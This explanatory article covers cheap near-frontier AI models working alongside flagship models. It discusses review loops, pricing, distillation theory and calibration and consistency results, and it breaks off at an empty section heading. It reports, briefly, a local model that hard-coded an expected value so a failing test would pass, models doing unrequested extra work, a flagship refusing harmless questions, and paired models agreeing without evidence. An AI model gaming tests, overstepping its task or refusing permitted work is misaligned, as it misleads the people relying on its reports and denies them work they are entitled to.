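# How cheaper near-frontier AI models behave when paired with expensive ones

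## Cheap near-frontier models and the workflows that pair them with expensive ones

AI developers sell their language models in tiers. The top tier is the flagship, a developer's most capable and most expensive public model at a given time. Cheap models cost a fraction as much and score nearly as well on some benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Some programmers and companies pair the two, so that one model writes, plans or decides and the other checks.

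Suppose a programmer wants to change the code that retries failed card payments. A cheap model, the writer, produces the change. A flagship model, the reviewer, reports three faults, or findings: a retry might charge a customer twice, an error message is vague, and no test covers a timeout. The double charge is a blocking finding, which the writer must resolve before the reviewer will accept the work. The writer fixes the message, adds a test, and replies that the payment service already rejects duplicate charges. The reviewer accepts this for most cases, but raises the case where the service has deleted its record of the first charge, and also finds a flaw in the new test. The writer adds a safeguard, and the reviewer finds a gap in it. After six rounds, the change is three times its original length and the reviewer is still reporting reasonable findings.

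It isn't obvious why this happens. The two models may score only a few points apart on a benchmark, so you would expect them to agree fairly quickly about whether a piece of code is right.

The exchange is invented, but the arrangement is in real use. In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, the software engineer Nitish Mane (2026) describes splitting work between a flagship model that plans and reviews, a rented model that reads long files, and a model on Mane's own machine that writes the code. The local model, with 27 billion parameters, came close to a frontier model at applying a change that Mane had already written down, but it was poor at checking its own work. On a task where the honest result was a failing test, it wrote the expected value straight into the code in 10 of 13 configurations so that the test passed. One of Mane's rules is "Escalate instead of looping", meaning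 that a review the models cannot resolve goes up a tier instead of through another round. This is one engineer's account, it covers local models from a single family, and it includes no log of a review that continued for too long. The rule does suggest, though, that people who build these systems expect such reviews.

### How a model becomes cheap

A developer can make a model cheap in at least four ways, and can combine them.

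The simplest way to make a model cheaper is to make it smaller. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with fewer of them generally needs less computing for each token, the word fragment that models read and write. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (Meta, 2026) presents Muse Ember in these terms. Smaller models are not always worse. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) points to a DeepSeek model with 304 billion parameters that ranks ahead of a rival with 428 billion.

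Developers often use distillation to make small models better than their size would suggest. A student model learns to imitate the outputs or output probabilities of a teacher model. How much of the teacher's reliability the student picks up along with the answers depends on the details of the training.

A model can also do less reasoning per answer. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, the customer pays for that text, and most developers offer an effort setting that controls its length. Meta's article gives results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a similarly cheap Anthropic model, on the Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Haiku scored 24.6 at medium effort and 36.2 at maximum effort, while its cost per task rose from $0.092 to $0.411. More effort does not always help, though. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports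 in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* that Opus 5 lost marks on a coding benchmark at high effort because it did extra things nobody had asked for.

Finally, a developer can charge less for much the same design by running the model more efficiently or accepting a thinner profit margin. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half their predecessors' rates or less, and attributed the cut to better inference (running a trained model) and better caching (reusing text already processed). But both models were new and scored higher than their predecessors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cut came from efficiency and how much from design changes.

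This difficulty is common. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives the model's price, effort settings and many test results, but not its size or whether Anthropic distilled it. For the earlier Opus 4.5, which cost a third as much per token as its predecessor, the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* lists the parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. Willison said the size of the older GPT-5.6 Luna was unknown, but presumably well above 27 billion parameters.

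People have made three different guesses about how Opus 5 differs from Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship at the time. Mowshowitz writes that Opus 5 is smaller. A user Mowshowitz quotes calls it a "quantized Fable", meaning the same model with its parameters stored at lower precision. Mowshowitz also speculates that Anthropic concentrated Opus 5's training on bounded tasks under another model's direction, and that this shaped its manner. If the last guess is right, a fault in Opus 5 would be a product of what Anthropic trained it to do, and would be little evidence about small or distilled models in general. When people call a commercial model "distilled", they are often inferring it from its price, scores and style.

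### Prices and scores in late 2026

Anthropic launched Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, half the price of Fable 5. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, at half the cost per task. The saving was smaller when the evaluation firm Vals AI, quoted by Mowshowitz, tested the models on application building, because Opus 5 used many more tokens. It cost $33.88 per task, compared with $41.71 for Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.7, cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6, even though the price per token was the same.

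Meta's models are much further apart in price. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Muse Ember scored 36 on the Intelligence Index in November at $0.14 per task, while Meta's larger Muse Wonder scored 44 at $6.95. A month later Meta replaced Ember with Muse Ember 1.1, which scored 41 at $0.08 per task, about a ninetieth of Muse Wonder's cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). On the firm's separate index of coding agents (models that work on code in steps, with tools), Ember 1.1 leads Muse Wonder 46 to 44.

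But Muse Wonder is far behind the best public model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's newest flagship 65 points, at $26.54 per task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts two models closer to that score, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57. Sol scores about five points below OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and costs a quarter as much per token. It matches the flagship that Astra replaced, at roughly 15% of the cost per task.

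Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Opus 5 led an earlier version with 61, and its successor, Opus 5.5, led version 4.3.2 with 58, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

Even within one version, an equal average leaves a lot open. Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 both scored 36 in November:

| Measure | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
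| Intelligence Index | 36 | 36 |
| Cost per task | $0.14 | $0.41 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding through a command line) | 40.9% | 32.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (engineering changes fit to merge) | 27.2% | 34.9% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual questions right) | 21.1% | 34.7% |
| Hallucination rate (guessing when it does not know) | 17.4% | about twice Ember's |

Ember declined to answer 64% of the factual questions. Haiku answered more of them correctly but also guessed more often. As a reviewer, Ember might therefore leave real faults unmentioned, while Haiku might report faults that don't exist, though a test of factual recall is only weak evidence of this.

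An average score can also rise while a model gets worse at something useful. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but three points lower on the coding-agent index, mostly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. Muse Ember 1.1 gained five points over Ember, but its hallucination rate rose from 17.4% to 24.2%. Scores also depend on test conditions. Meta lists Haiku at 39.2 on Terminal-Bench, using the best published result from any harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), while Artificial Analysis measured 32.8%.

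The current index averages nine benchmarks, including office work, coding, physics and factual knowledge. None of them pairs one model with another, so a model's score doesn't directly measure how it responds to criticism or when it stops criticising another model's work. Models with similar scores can also differ considerably on some tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but uses Fable for tasks that are difficult, very complex or long. This is one user's judgement, but people are also most likely to want a second model for those tasks.

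### The main pairings

The payment example pairs a writer with a reviewer, and either model can take either role. The pair forms a review loop when the reviewer repeatedly reports findings and the writer revises after each report.

A planner-executor workflow divides the job earlier, with the flagship breaking the work into steps and one or more cheap models carrying them out. Several users Mowshowitz quotes had Fable 5 plan and Opus 5 execute, and liked the results. One who put Opus 5 in charge found it disjointed on long tasks and considered it a good coder that needed "an adult in the room".

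A cheap worker model can do the whole job itself and consult an expensive flagship model, its adviser, when it detects that it needs help. Passing a question or task to the more expensive model is called escalation. How well this works depends largely on whether the cheap model can recognize what it can't handle alone.

In debate, two or more models answer the same question, read each other's arguments, and then defend or revise their answers. A vote, a judge or agreement among the models decides the final answer.

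All of these workflows save money only if the flagship reads and writes little. Mane warns of a "verification tax", where a reviewer that reads everything the writer read moves the cost instead of removing it. Mane recommends showing the reviewer only the change and the specification. The cost of repeated reviews also adds up. Suppose one review by Muse Wonder costs about $0.35, a twentieth of the cost of running it on a whole benchmark task. That is more than four times the cost of having Muse Ember 1.1 do the task, and ten such reviews cost half as much as having Muse Wonder do it.

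### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The overconfidence gap, which is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, measures one part of calibration.

Imagine three models that each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right.

- Model A states 90% confidence on 80 answers, of which 72 are right, and 40% on the other 20, of which 8 are right. Its mean confidence is 80%, so its gap is zero.
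- Model B states 95% on everything. Its gap is 15 points.
- Model C states 80% on everything. Its gap is zero, like A's.

If a rule sends every answer below 50% confidence to the flagship, Model A escalates 20 questions, which include 12 of its 20 errors. B and C escalate none. All three have the same accuracy, and A and C have the same gap, but only A's confidence is useful for deciding when to escalate. A workflow therefore needs both a small gap and confidence that is lower on wrong answers.

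Price alone is a poor guide to which models will be confidently wrong. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-5.6 Sol, when used as an editor, often stated 99% confidence in something clearly wrong and then backed down when challenged, while Opus 5 and Fable 5 almost never did so. Other users in the same article complain that Opus 5 is confidently wrong. These are impressions from different kinds of work, so controlled tests are needed to settle the question.

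### Three senses of convergence

A review loop can converge, or settle, in three senses that may not occur together.

The models agree when the reviewer accepts the work or both sides of a debate give the same answer. They may have good reasons, they may share a blind spot, or one may have shown conformity, changing its answer because the other disagreed, not because its reasons were persuasive. Agreement that the evidence does not support is false consensus. In Mane's trial with the failing test, a reviewer that looked only at the passing result would have approved a program that did not work.

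The work may stop changing even if the reviewer and writer haven't agreed. For example, the reviewer can repeat its blocking finding and the writer its reply, leaving the file the same after round five as after round three.

Or the work may be correct, meaning it does what it should. The payment code might have been correct by round two, with the later rounds adding only length and perhaps a new fault. Establishing correctness takes a check from outside the exchange, such as a sound test, a known answer, or a person who knows the system, because neither model's word is enough.

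An automatic loop can easily use agreement or stability as a stopping rule, because a program can detect an acceptance message or compare two versions of a file. Correctness is as easy to use only when somebody can write the check in advance. Mane assigns a step to the flagship if nobody can write its acceptance check before the step runs, because such a step calls for judgement. On those steps, the loop can stop only on agreement, stability or a cap on the number of rounds.

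## Theory: what a distilled model inherits from its teacher

A cheap model that can't detect its own mistakes can't judge when to escalate. As a writer, it may defend bad work or abandon good work when a reviewer objects. The training objective used in distillation gives some reason to expect this problem in distilled models.

Nearly all the evidence on this comes from open models, with between 86 million and 70 billion parameters.

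### The distillation objective

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then choosing one. In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all the tokens, not only the teacher's first choice. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified form is:

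```
L = (1 − α) · CE + α · KL(P ‖ Q)

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v  P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )
```

L is the loss, the number that training reduces. CE, the cross-entropy, penalizes the student for giving a low probability to the token that comes next in the training text. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities, Q, are from the teacher's, P. v is a token, and Σ_v sums over the whole vocabulary. The weight α runs from 0 (learn only from the text) to 1 (learn only from the teacher). The full version also has a temperature, which can flatten both sets of probabilities so that the teacher's less likely choices count for more.

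Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher assigns 90% to Canberra and 10% to Sydney, while the student assigns 60% and 40%. The KL divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student therefore learns the teacher's confidence as well as its answer. The KL term doesn't measure whether 90% is the right level of confidence for the student, which may have less knowledge than the teacher.

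The formula above is the forward divergence. Swapping P and Q gives the reverse divergence, which on-policy distillation often uses. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) explains why the direction matters. The forward version makes a small student spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, and also over nonsensical text that lies in between. The reverse version lets the student concentrate on the teacher's main choices, which suits a small model better but makes its output less varied.

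In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, but the teacher's scores can be misleading. Zhan and colleagues had students answer each prompt 16 times and compared the losses on right and wrong attempts. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the wrong attempt had the lower loss on 36% of prompts in a mathematics test and 60% in a general-knowledge test. The scores were not reliably better with a 32-billion-parameter teacher, for which the figures were 35% and 66%. The loss is summed over the whole attempt, so the attempt's length also affects it.

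### A teacher that has seen the answer

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a popular kind of on-policy distillation teaches overconfidence. In the methods it studies, the same model is both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees privileged context, such as a worked solution. One method, SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), takes the solution from the dataset. Another, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), uses one of the model's own successful answers.

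The prompt tells the model to end each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. The loss is then:

```
L(θ) = E [ Σ_t  KL( π_θ(· | y_<t, x)  ‖  π_θ(· | y_<t, x, z) ) ]
```

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is the question, z is the privileged context, y is the student's answer, and y_<t is the part of that answer before token t. π_θ(· | …) is the model's probabilities for the next token given what follows the bar, and E averages over questions, contexts and answers. The two sides of the divergence are the same except that the teacher's side includes z.

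In each round of training, the model writes an answer without seeing the solution, then scores every token of that answer both with and without the solution. The update moves the probabilities computed without the solution toward those computed with it.

The stated confidence is part of the answer, so the student learns to imitate it too. Suppose the teacher gives "1.0" a probability of 95% and "0.6" a probability of 5% at the confidence token, while the student gives them 30% and 70%. The divergence is about 1.5, and the student can reduce it only by writing "1.0" more often. Zhang and colleagues argue that the student picks up the teacher's certainty without the solution that justified it.

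They state this as three propositions. R = 1 means a correct answer, μ(X) is the model's chance of success given only the question X, and μ(X, Z) is its chance given both X and the privileged context Z.

- **Information gap.** If Z carries information about success that X doesn't, written I(R; Z | X) > 0, then no function of X alone can reproduce μ(X, Z). The best guess, measured by squared error, is μ(X), and some error always remains.
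- **Entropy collapse.** Entropy, H, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible lines of reasoning, A. If Z carries information about which line to take, then on average H(A | X, Z) < H(A | X). A student that copies the teacher therefore becomes more decided than its own information warrants.
- **Optimism bias.** Developers choose contexts that help. If those contexts never lower the expected chance of success and sometimes raise it, then the average of μ(X, Z) − μ(X) is above zero, so the student's target is too high.

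Suppose a chemistry question has two possible methods, one that always gives the right answer and one that never does. Half the available notes point to the right method and half are misleading. The model picks the right method 90% of the time with a helpful note, 30% with a misleading note, and 60% with no note.

A student given only the question has no information about whether the teacher's chance of success is 90% or 30%. Its best prediction is 60%, which is always 30 points off. The entropy is 0.97 bits without a note and averages 0.68 bits with one. If the developer trains only with helpful notes, the target becomes 90% for a model that succeeds 60% of the time.

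The mathematics is simple, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. The third proposition is nearly circular, because contexts chosen to raise the success rate will raise it. The first two proofs assume that the model's behavior without a note is the average of its behavior with the various notes. That holds in the example, where 60% is the average of 90% and 30%, but a longer prompt may change a real model's behavior for reasons unrelated to the information it contains. *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point, that privileged context changes the teacher's behavior as well as the information available to it.

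The theory also doesn't quite explain why the teacher is so confident at the confidence token. The teacher sees both the solution and the student's own attempt, so it could in principle notice a mistake and give a low number. One possible reason it doesn't is that the worked example in the SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues print ends with a confidence of 1.0, which the model could be copying.

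The propositions imply that the student's target is too high, but the overconfidence gap can still shrink because training also raises accuracy. If the model in the example starts with 85% stated confidence and 60% accuracy, and ends with 90% confidence and 75% accuracy, its gap shrinks from 25 points to 15.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on chemistry questions (Science Q&A) and on choosing the right software tool for a request (Tool Use). The results columns give approximate figures for, in order, mean stated confidence, accuracy, the overconfidence gap, and the gap after a repair called CaOPD.

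| Model and task | Before training | After SDFT | After SDPO | Gap with CaOPD (SDFT / SDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Science Q&A | 89.7 / 31.0 / 58.7 | 97.2 / 49.1 / 48.1 | 93.5 / 80.6 / 12.9 | −11.8 / −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Tool Use | 97.1 / 64.7 / 32.4 | 99.6 / 67.6 / 32.0 | 97.3 / 66.2 / 31.1 | −0.7 / −5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Science Q&A | 83.1 / 33.8 / 49.3 | 88.2 / 45.2 / 43.0 | 94.9 / 63.0 / 31.9 | 8.1 / 22.7 |
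| Olmo-3-7B, Tool Use | 91.1 / 54.4 / 36.7 | 98.1 / 67.6 / 30.5 | 98.5 / 68.0 / 30.5 | 17.0 / 11.0 |

Distillation shrank the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in all eight reported comparisons, although the paper's text says it expands the gap in almost all settings. Stated confidence rose every time, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry under SDPO, the gap fell from 58.7 points to 12.9.

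Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a right answer gets strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. For Qwen3-8B on Tool Use, SDFT cut this rate from 39.6% to 8.5%, because the model now reported almost total confidence in nearly every answer. Those scores would have given an escalation rule little basis for choosing which answers to escalate. This was the worst of the eight comparisons. The rate fell in one other and rose in the remaining six.

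The theory fits the results better on unfamiliar tasks, where the student keeps its new certainty but gains less accuracy. When the researchers trained a model with SDFT on one task and tested it on the other, the gap was wider than before training in all four cases. In three of them the increase was less than a point, too small to mean much. In the fourth, Olmo was trained on Tool Use and tested on chemistry questions, and the gap grew from 49.3 points to 57.4.

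CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation) changes only the stated confidence, not the teacher's reasoning. The student attempts each question several times, eight by default, and a checker counts the correct answers. If three of the eight are correct, CaOPD replaces the confidence in the student's answer, and any confidence in the teacher's context, with 0.375. Training then continues as before. With a single attempt, the target could only be 0 or 1, which would push the model back toward extreme confidence statements.

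For Qwen3-8B on Tool Use, adding CaOPD to SDFT cut the gap from 32.0 points to −0.7. The model gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 55.5% of the time, up from 8.5%, and accuracy rose slightly. In one test, both versions were asked to fetch a Bible verse and filled in optional settings that nobody had requested. The SDFT version stated a confidence of 1.00 and the CaOPD version 0.10.

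CaOPD also kept accuracy on the chemistry questions at 80.3%, almost the same as SDPO alone, whereas two reinforcement-learning methods that penalize miscalibration reached only 65.8% and 61.6%. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts.)

The repair was uneven, making Qwen3-8B underconfident on chemistry under SDFT and leaving Olmo with a gap of 22.7 points under SDPO. Zhang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar tasks give limited support to their claim that CaOPD teaches a general skill of self-assessment. After CaOPD training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B stated 95.4% confidence on Tool Use and got 64.7% right, a gap nearly as large as before any training.

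CaOPD's success shows that developers can change a model's stated confidence without changing its answers much. But both models were very overconfident before the experiment, so it doesn't show that distillation caused the overconfidence.

The experiment also doesn't show that cheap models are more overconfident than expensive ones. The teacher and the student were the same model, so no large model was training a smaller one. Under SDFT, Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all stated close to 100% confidence. The paper also finds most commercial flagships overconfident on the chemistry questions, with Claude Opus 4.6 a clear exception. The authors attribute this overconfidence partly to on-policy distillation, but outsiders don't know how the developers trained those models.

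### From a large teacher to a small student

A flagship that teaches a cheap model may not have seen the solutions, but its greater ability could have a similar effect. Suppose a flagship solves 90% of some class of problems and states 90% confidence. A student that learns to solve 70% of them and copies the flagship's confidence will be overconfident by 20 points, even though its teacher is calibrated. Zhang and colleagues' proofs don't cover a teacher and student that are different models, but the reasoning is much the same.

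For agents, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define a calibration-transfer gap. They start with an estimator, R, that reads the history of a task so far and gives the probability that the whole task will succeed. The estimator is well calibrated on the teacher's runs. The gap is its largest error when somebody applies it to the student's runs:

```
Δ = sup_c | E_S[ Y | R(h) = c ] − c |
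```

Here h is the history so far, Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E_S averages over runs by the student. For each estimate c, the formula compares c with the student's success rate, and sup_c takes the largest difference. Suppose the estimator gives an 80% chance of success after a certain kind of failed test, and the teacher finishes 80% of those runs. If the student finishes only 55%, the gap is at least 25 points.

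Lin and colleagues give two reasons why the gap might be large. The student's small errors accumulate and take it into situations that the teacher rarely met. Even in the same situation, the student may be unable to do what the teacher would have done next. On-policy distillation may help with the first problem, because the student trains on its own runs, but it can't guarantee that the student will acquire the teacher's ability to recover.

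A company could make this error by setting its escalation threshold using a flagship's logs and then applying it to a cheap model. The gap isn't quite the same as a student's misplaced confidence in its own answers, because the estimator can be a separate program.

How often this happens in practice is unknown. Lin and colleagues reviewed a core set of 120 papers and found none that measured how well confidence predicted task success when a distilled student did the task. They conclude that whether calibration transfers to smaller student agents "remains largely untested".

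On simpler tasks, a student can be better calibrated than its teacher. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) tested a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 86 million on multiple-choice algebra problems. They defined confidence as the probability a model assigned to its top choice. The teacher averaged 74.5% confidence and 44.7% accuracy, a gap of about 30 points. Even an ordinary distilled student had a smaller gap of about 21 points, with 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy.

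Brown and Russell then trained a probe, a small network that reads the teacher's internal activity and predicts the right answer. The probe was more accurate than the teacher's own output and well calibrated, with 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy. A student that learned from the probe averaged 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, a gap of only 6 points. So the teacher's internal activity held better information about the answer than its output did, and distillation could pass some of that information to the student.

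This student is far less capable than a near-frontier model. It is a classifier that picks one of five options and writes no arguments, and its accuracy is less than ten percentage points above chance. Its small gap doesn't show that it was less confident when it was wrong. The probe also needed access to the teacher's internal activity, which a commercial model's developer has but its customers don't.

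Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, also finds that distillation does not necessarily transfer calibration, and proposes a method to transfer it separately. The compact model outputs a set of probability distributions built to contain the large model's distribution with high probability. This set can be too wide to be useful when the compact model is poor, so Huang extends the method to have the compact model handle the inputs on which its decision is likely to match the large model's and escalate the rest.

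### Style, knowledge and other traits

Calibration is one of several things a student may fail to learn from its teacher. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were competitive with ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the models had learned its style and little of its factual knowledge. Those students were much weaker than today's cheap models, and they learned only from the teacher's text, not its probabilities.

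More recent work suggests that knowledge and reasoning transfer at different rates. He et al. trained students with 1 billion parameters and varied how strongly they were trained to imitate the teacher. Moderate imitation from the start of training improved both reasoning and recall of facts. Distilling in mid-training, a later stage on carefully chosen text, improved reasoning, but the student learned facts more slowly than it would have from ordinary text.

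Their explanation is that a teacher tends to be confident about the next token in a mathematical solution and much less confident in general text. By mid-training, the student had already learned 67% of the test facts the teacher was most certain about, but only 5% of those the teacher was least certain about, so the facts it had left to learn were mostly ones the teacher taught badly.

He and colleagues fixed most of this by having the student imitate the teacher only where the teacher was confident, and learn from the text elsewhere. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, this improved reasoning by 71% over ordinary training and lowered factual recall by one percentage point. The difference in recall disappeared after post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. Some training methods therefore risk weak factual knowledge, but developers can largely avoid it.

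Students that learn to reason by imitating long worked answers may become less accurate about facts. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) compared five such models with the base models they were built from. All five had lower average accuracy on two sets of factual questions. Four lost less than three percentage points, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 35.2% to 25.6%. The paper also found that the five models' probabilities matched their accuracy poorly, and that their internal activity had lost some information about uncertainty.

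Like the distilled models, most models trained only with reinforcement learning got worse, while models trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning improved. These changes are relative to each model's own base model, so they don't show how the distilled models differed from their teachers.

Yao and colleagues describe "flaw repetition", in which a model keeps trying seemingly new lines of reasoning but makes the same underlying mistake each time. This could matter a good deal in a review loop, where a writer with this fault might answer each objection in new words without fixing anything. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes something similar in small distilled models, which repeated themselves and reflected for so long that they sometimes never gave an answer. The paper attributes this to copying the form of a large model's reasoning without its logic.

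It is harder to show that a student has generally copied its teacher's form without the substance. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how models vary the amount of reasoning they do across problems. Distilled models resembled their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, slightly less than their own base models did (correlations of 0.32 and 0.39), though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09). Their resemblance to human patterns fell more clearly, from 0.38 to 0.21 (p = 0.01).

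A student may pick up unwanted traits as well. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped responses 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary models. They declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, though declining was usually the honest response. But they protected private information better, leaking it in 50% of cases in one attack, compared with 97% for the ordinary models.

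According to the paper, distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biases. The figures are consistent with that, but they don't separate the teacher's influence from the effects of the training process. A cleaner test would train identical students on teachers that differ in a single trait.

Zhan and colleagues came closer to this by deliberately altering the teacher. They trained some teachers to be hard to distill without losing performance, to stop competitors from copying a model. Students of these teachers made confident false statements and lost much of their ability to correct themselves. A student can therefore pick up serious faults from a teacher that scores well, at least when the teacher was designed to cause them. A developer distilling its own flagship would have no reason to do this, so the results show how badly distillation can go wrong but are weak evidence of how a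 typical cheap model behaves.

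## Tests of single models: reliability and self-assessment

Outsiders can compare a cheap model with the same company's flagship by giving both the same questions, even though they can't see how OpenAI or Anthropic trained the cheap one. The result depends on whether testers measure how often a model succeeds on every repeated try, how often it answers wrongly when it could have declined, or how closely its confidence matches its accuracy.

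### Success on every try

A benchmark score is usually the chance that a model gets a task right on a single try. Somebody who runs similar tasks all day also needs to know how often the model gets every try right. If it succeeds on 90% of tries, and each try is independent of the others, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is:

```
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59
```

It matters a great deal whether a model's failures are independent from one try to the next. If an erratic model has a 90% chance of success on every task, and a steady model always gets the same 90 tasks out of 100 right and fails the other 10, both score 90% on a single try. Over five tries, the erratic model gets about 59 of the 100 tasks right every time, and the steady model gets 90. Trying again will often fix the erratic model's mistakes but will never fix the steady model's.

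In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote three close variants of each of 136 questions, which made 544 prompts. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools.

The strictest measure in the study, here called consistent accuracy, is the chance that a model gets all four versions of a question right on four tries each, or 16 right answers in a row. For a single prompt with c right answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all right is:

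```
C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)
```

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A model that gets five out of six tries right has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all right is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4), which is 5/15, or 33%. The researchers multiply the chances for the four versions of each question, then average the results over the questions.

These are the results for some of the models, each at the highest effort setting in the study:

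| Model | Single-try accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI's flagship) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google's flagship) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic's flagship) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
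| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

More expensive models are usually more consistent, and small differences in accuracy on one try become large over 16 tries. Sol, which costs a quarter as much per token as Astra, scores half a point lower on a single try and 5.5 points lower on consistent accuracy. The smallest models are much further behind. The margin of error on the consistent figures is about five points for Sol and Astra and six to eight for most of the others.

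All of these models are more consistent than the multiplication above suggests. If Astra's errors were independent, a single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it about a 70% chance of 16 right answers in a row. It scored 92.4% because its errors are concentrated in a few prompts that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

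Models with nearly the same single-try accuracy can differ widely in reliability. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 68.7% right on a single try and Claude Sonnet 5 got 66.6%, but their consistent accuracy was 18.6% and 32.9%. Flash-Lite could answer more of the prompts, getting 83.6% right at least once in four tries compared with 76.2% for Sonnet 5, but it was less dependable. The two models come from different developers and differ in many other ways, so this comparison is little evidence about whether price explains the difference.

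The cheaper model came out ahead twice in the table. Neon beat Google's flagship, and Sonnet 5.5 beat Opus 5.5, although both leads are within the margin of error. Sonnet's lead is partly due to Opus refusing to answer a few harmless questions. Opus gave slightly fewer wrong answers than Sonnet (7.1% of tries against 7.4%). If refusals and other missing answers count as right, Sonnet's lead shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.6.

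Sonnet's tie with Opus also depends on effort. At low effort, Opus still reached 61.1%, while Sonnet fell to 35.3%. A developer who chose Sonnet for its score at full effort and then lowered the effort to save money would lose about half of its consistency. Sonnet averaged 6,340 reasoning tokens per answer to match what Opus did with 252, which could use up much of the saving from its lower price per token. Not every cheaper model depends on effort in this way, since Neon scored about the same at low effort as at high.

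About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, a problem that matters little to someone pairing models to write code. On the mathematical and rule-following questions, which include sorting lists and editing strings of text, Neon and Carbon tied at 97.5%, Sol scored 96.0%, Haiku 5.5 scored 70.3% and Luna scored 30.0%. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to sort the errors by cause. It found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

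The scores understate how reliable these models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of mostly older models had failed. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original 136 questions correctly, and nobody measured how often a person would get 16 in a row right.

### Agents that repeat a task

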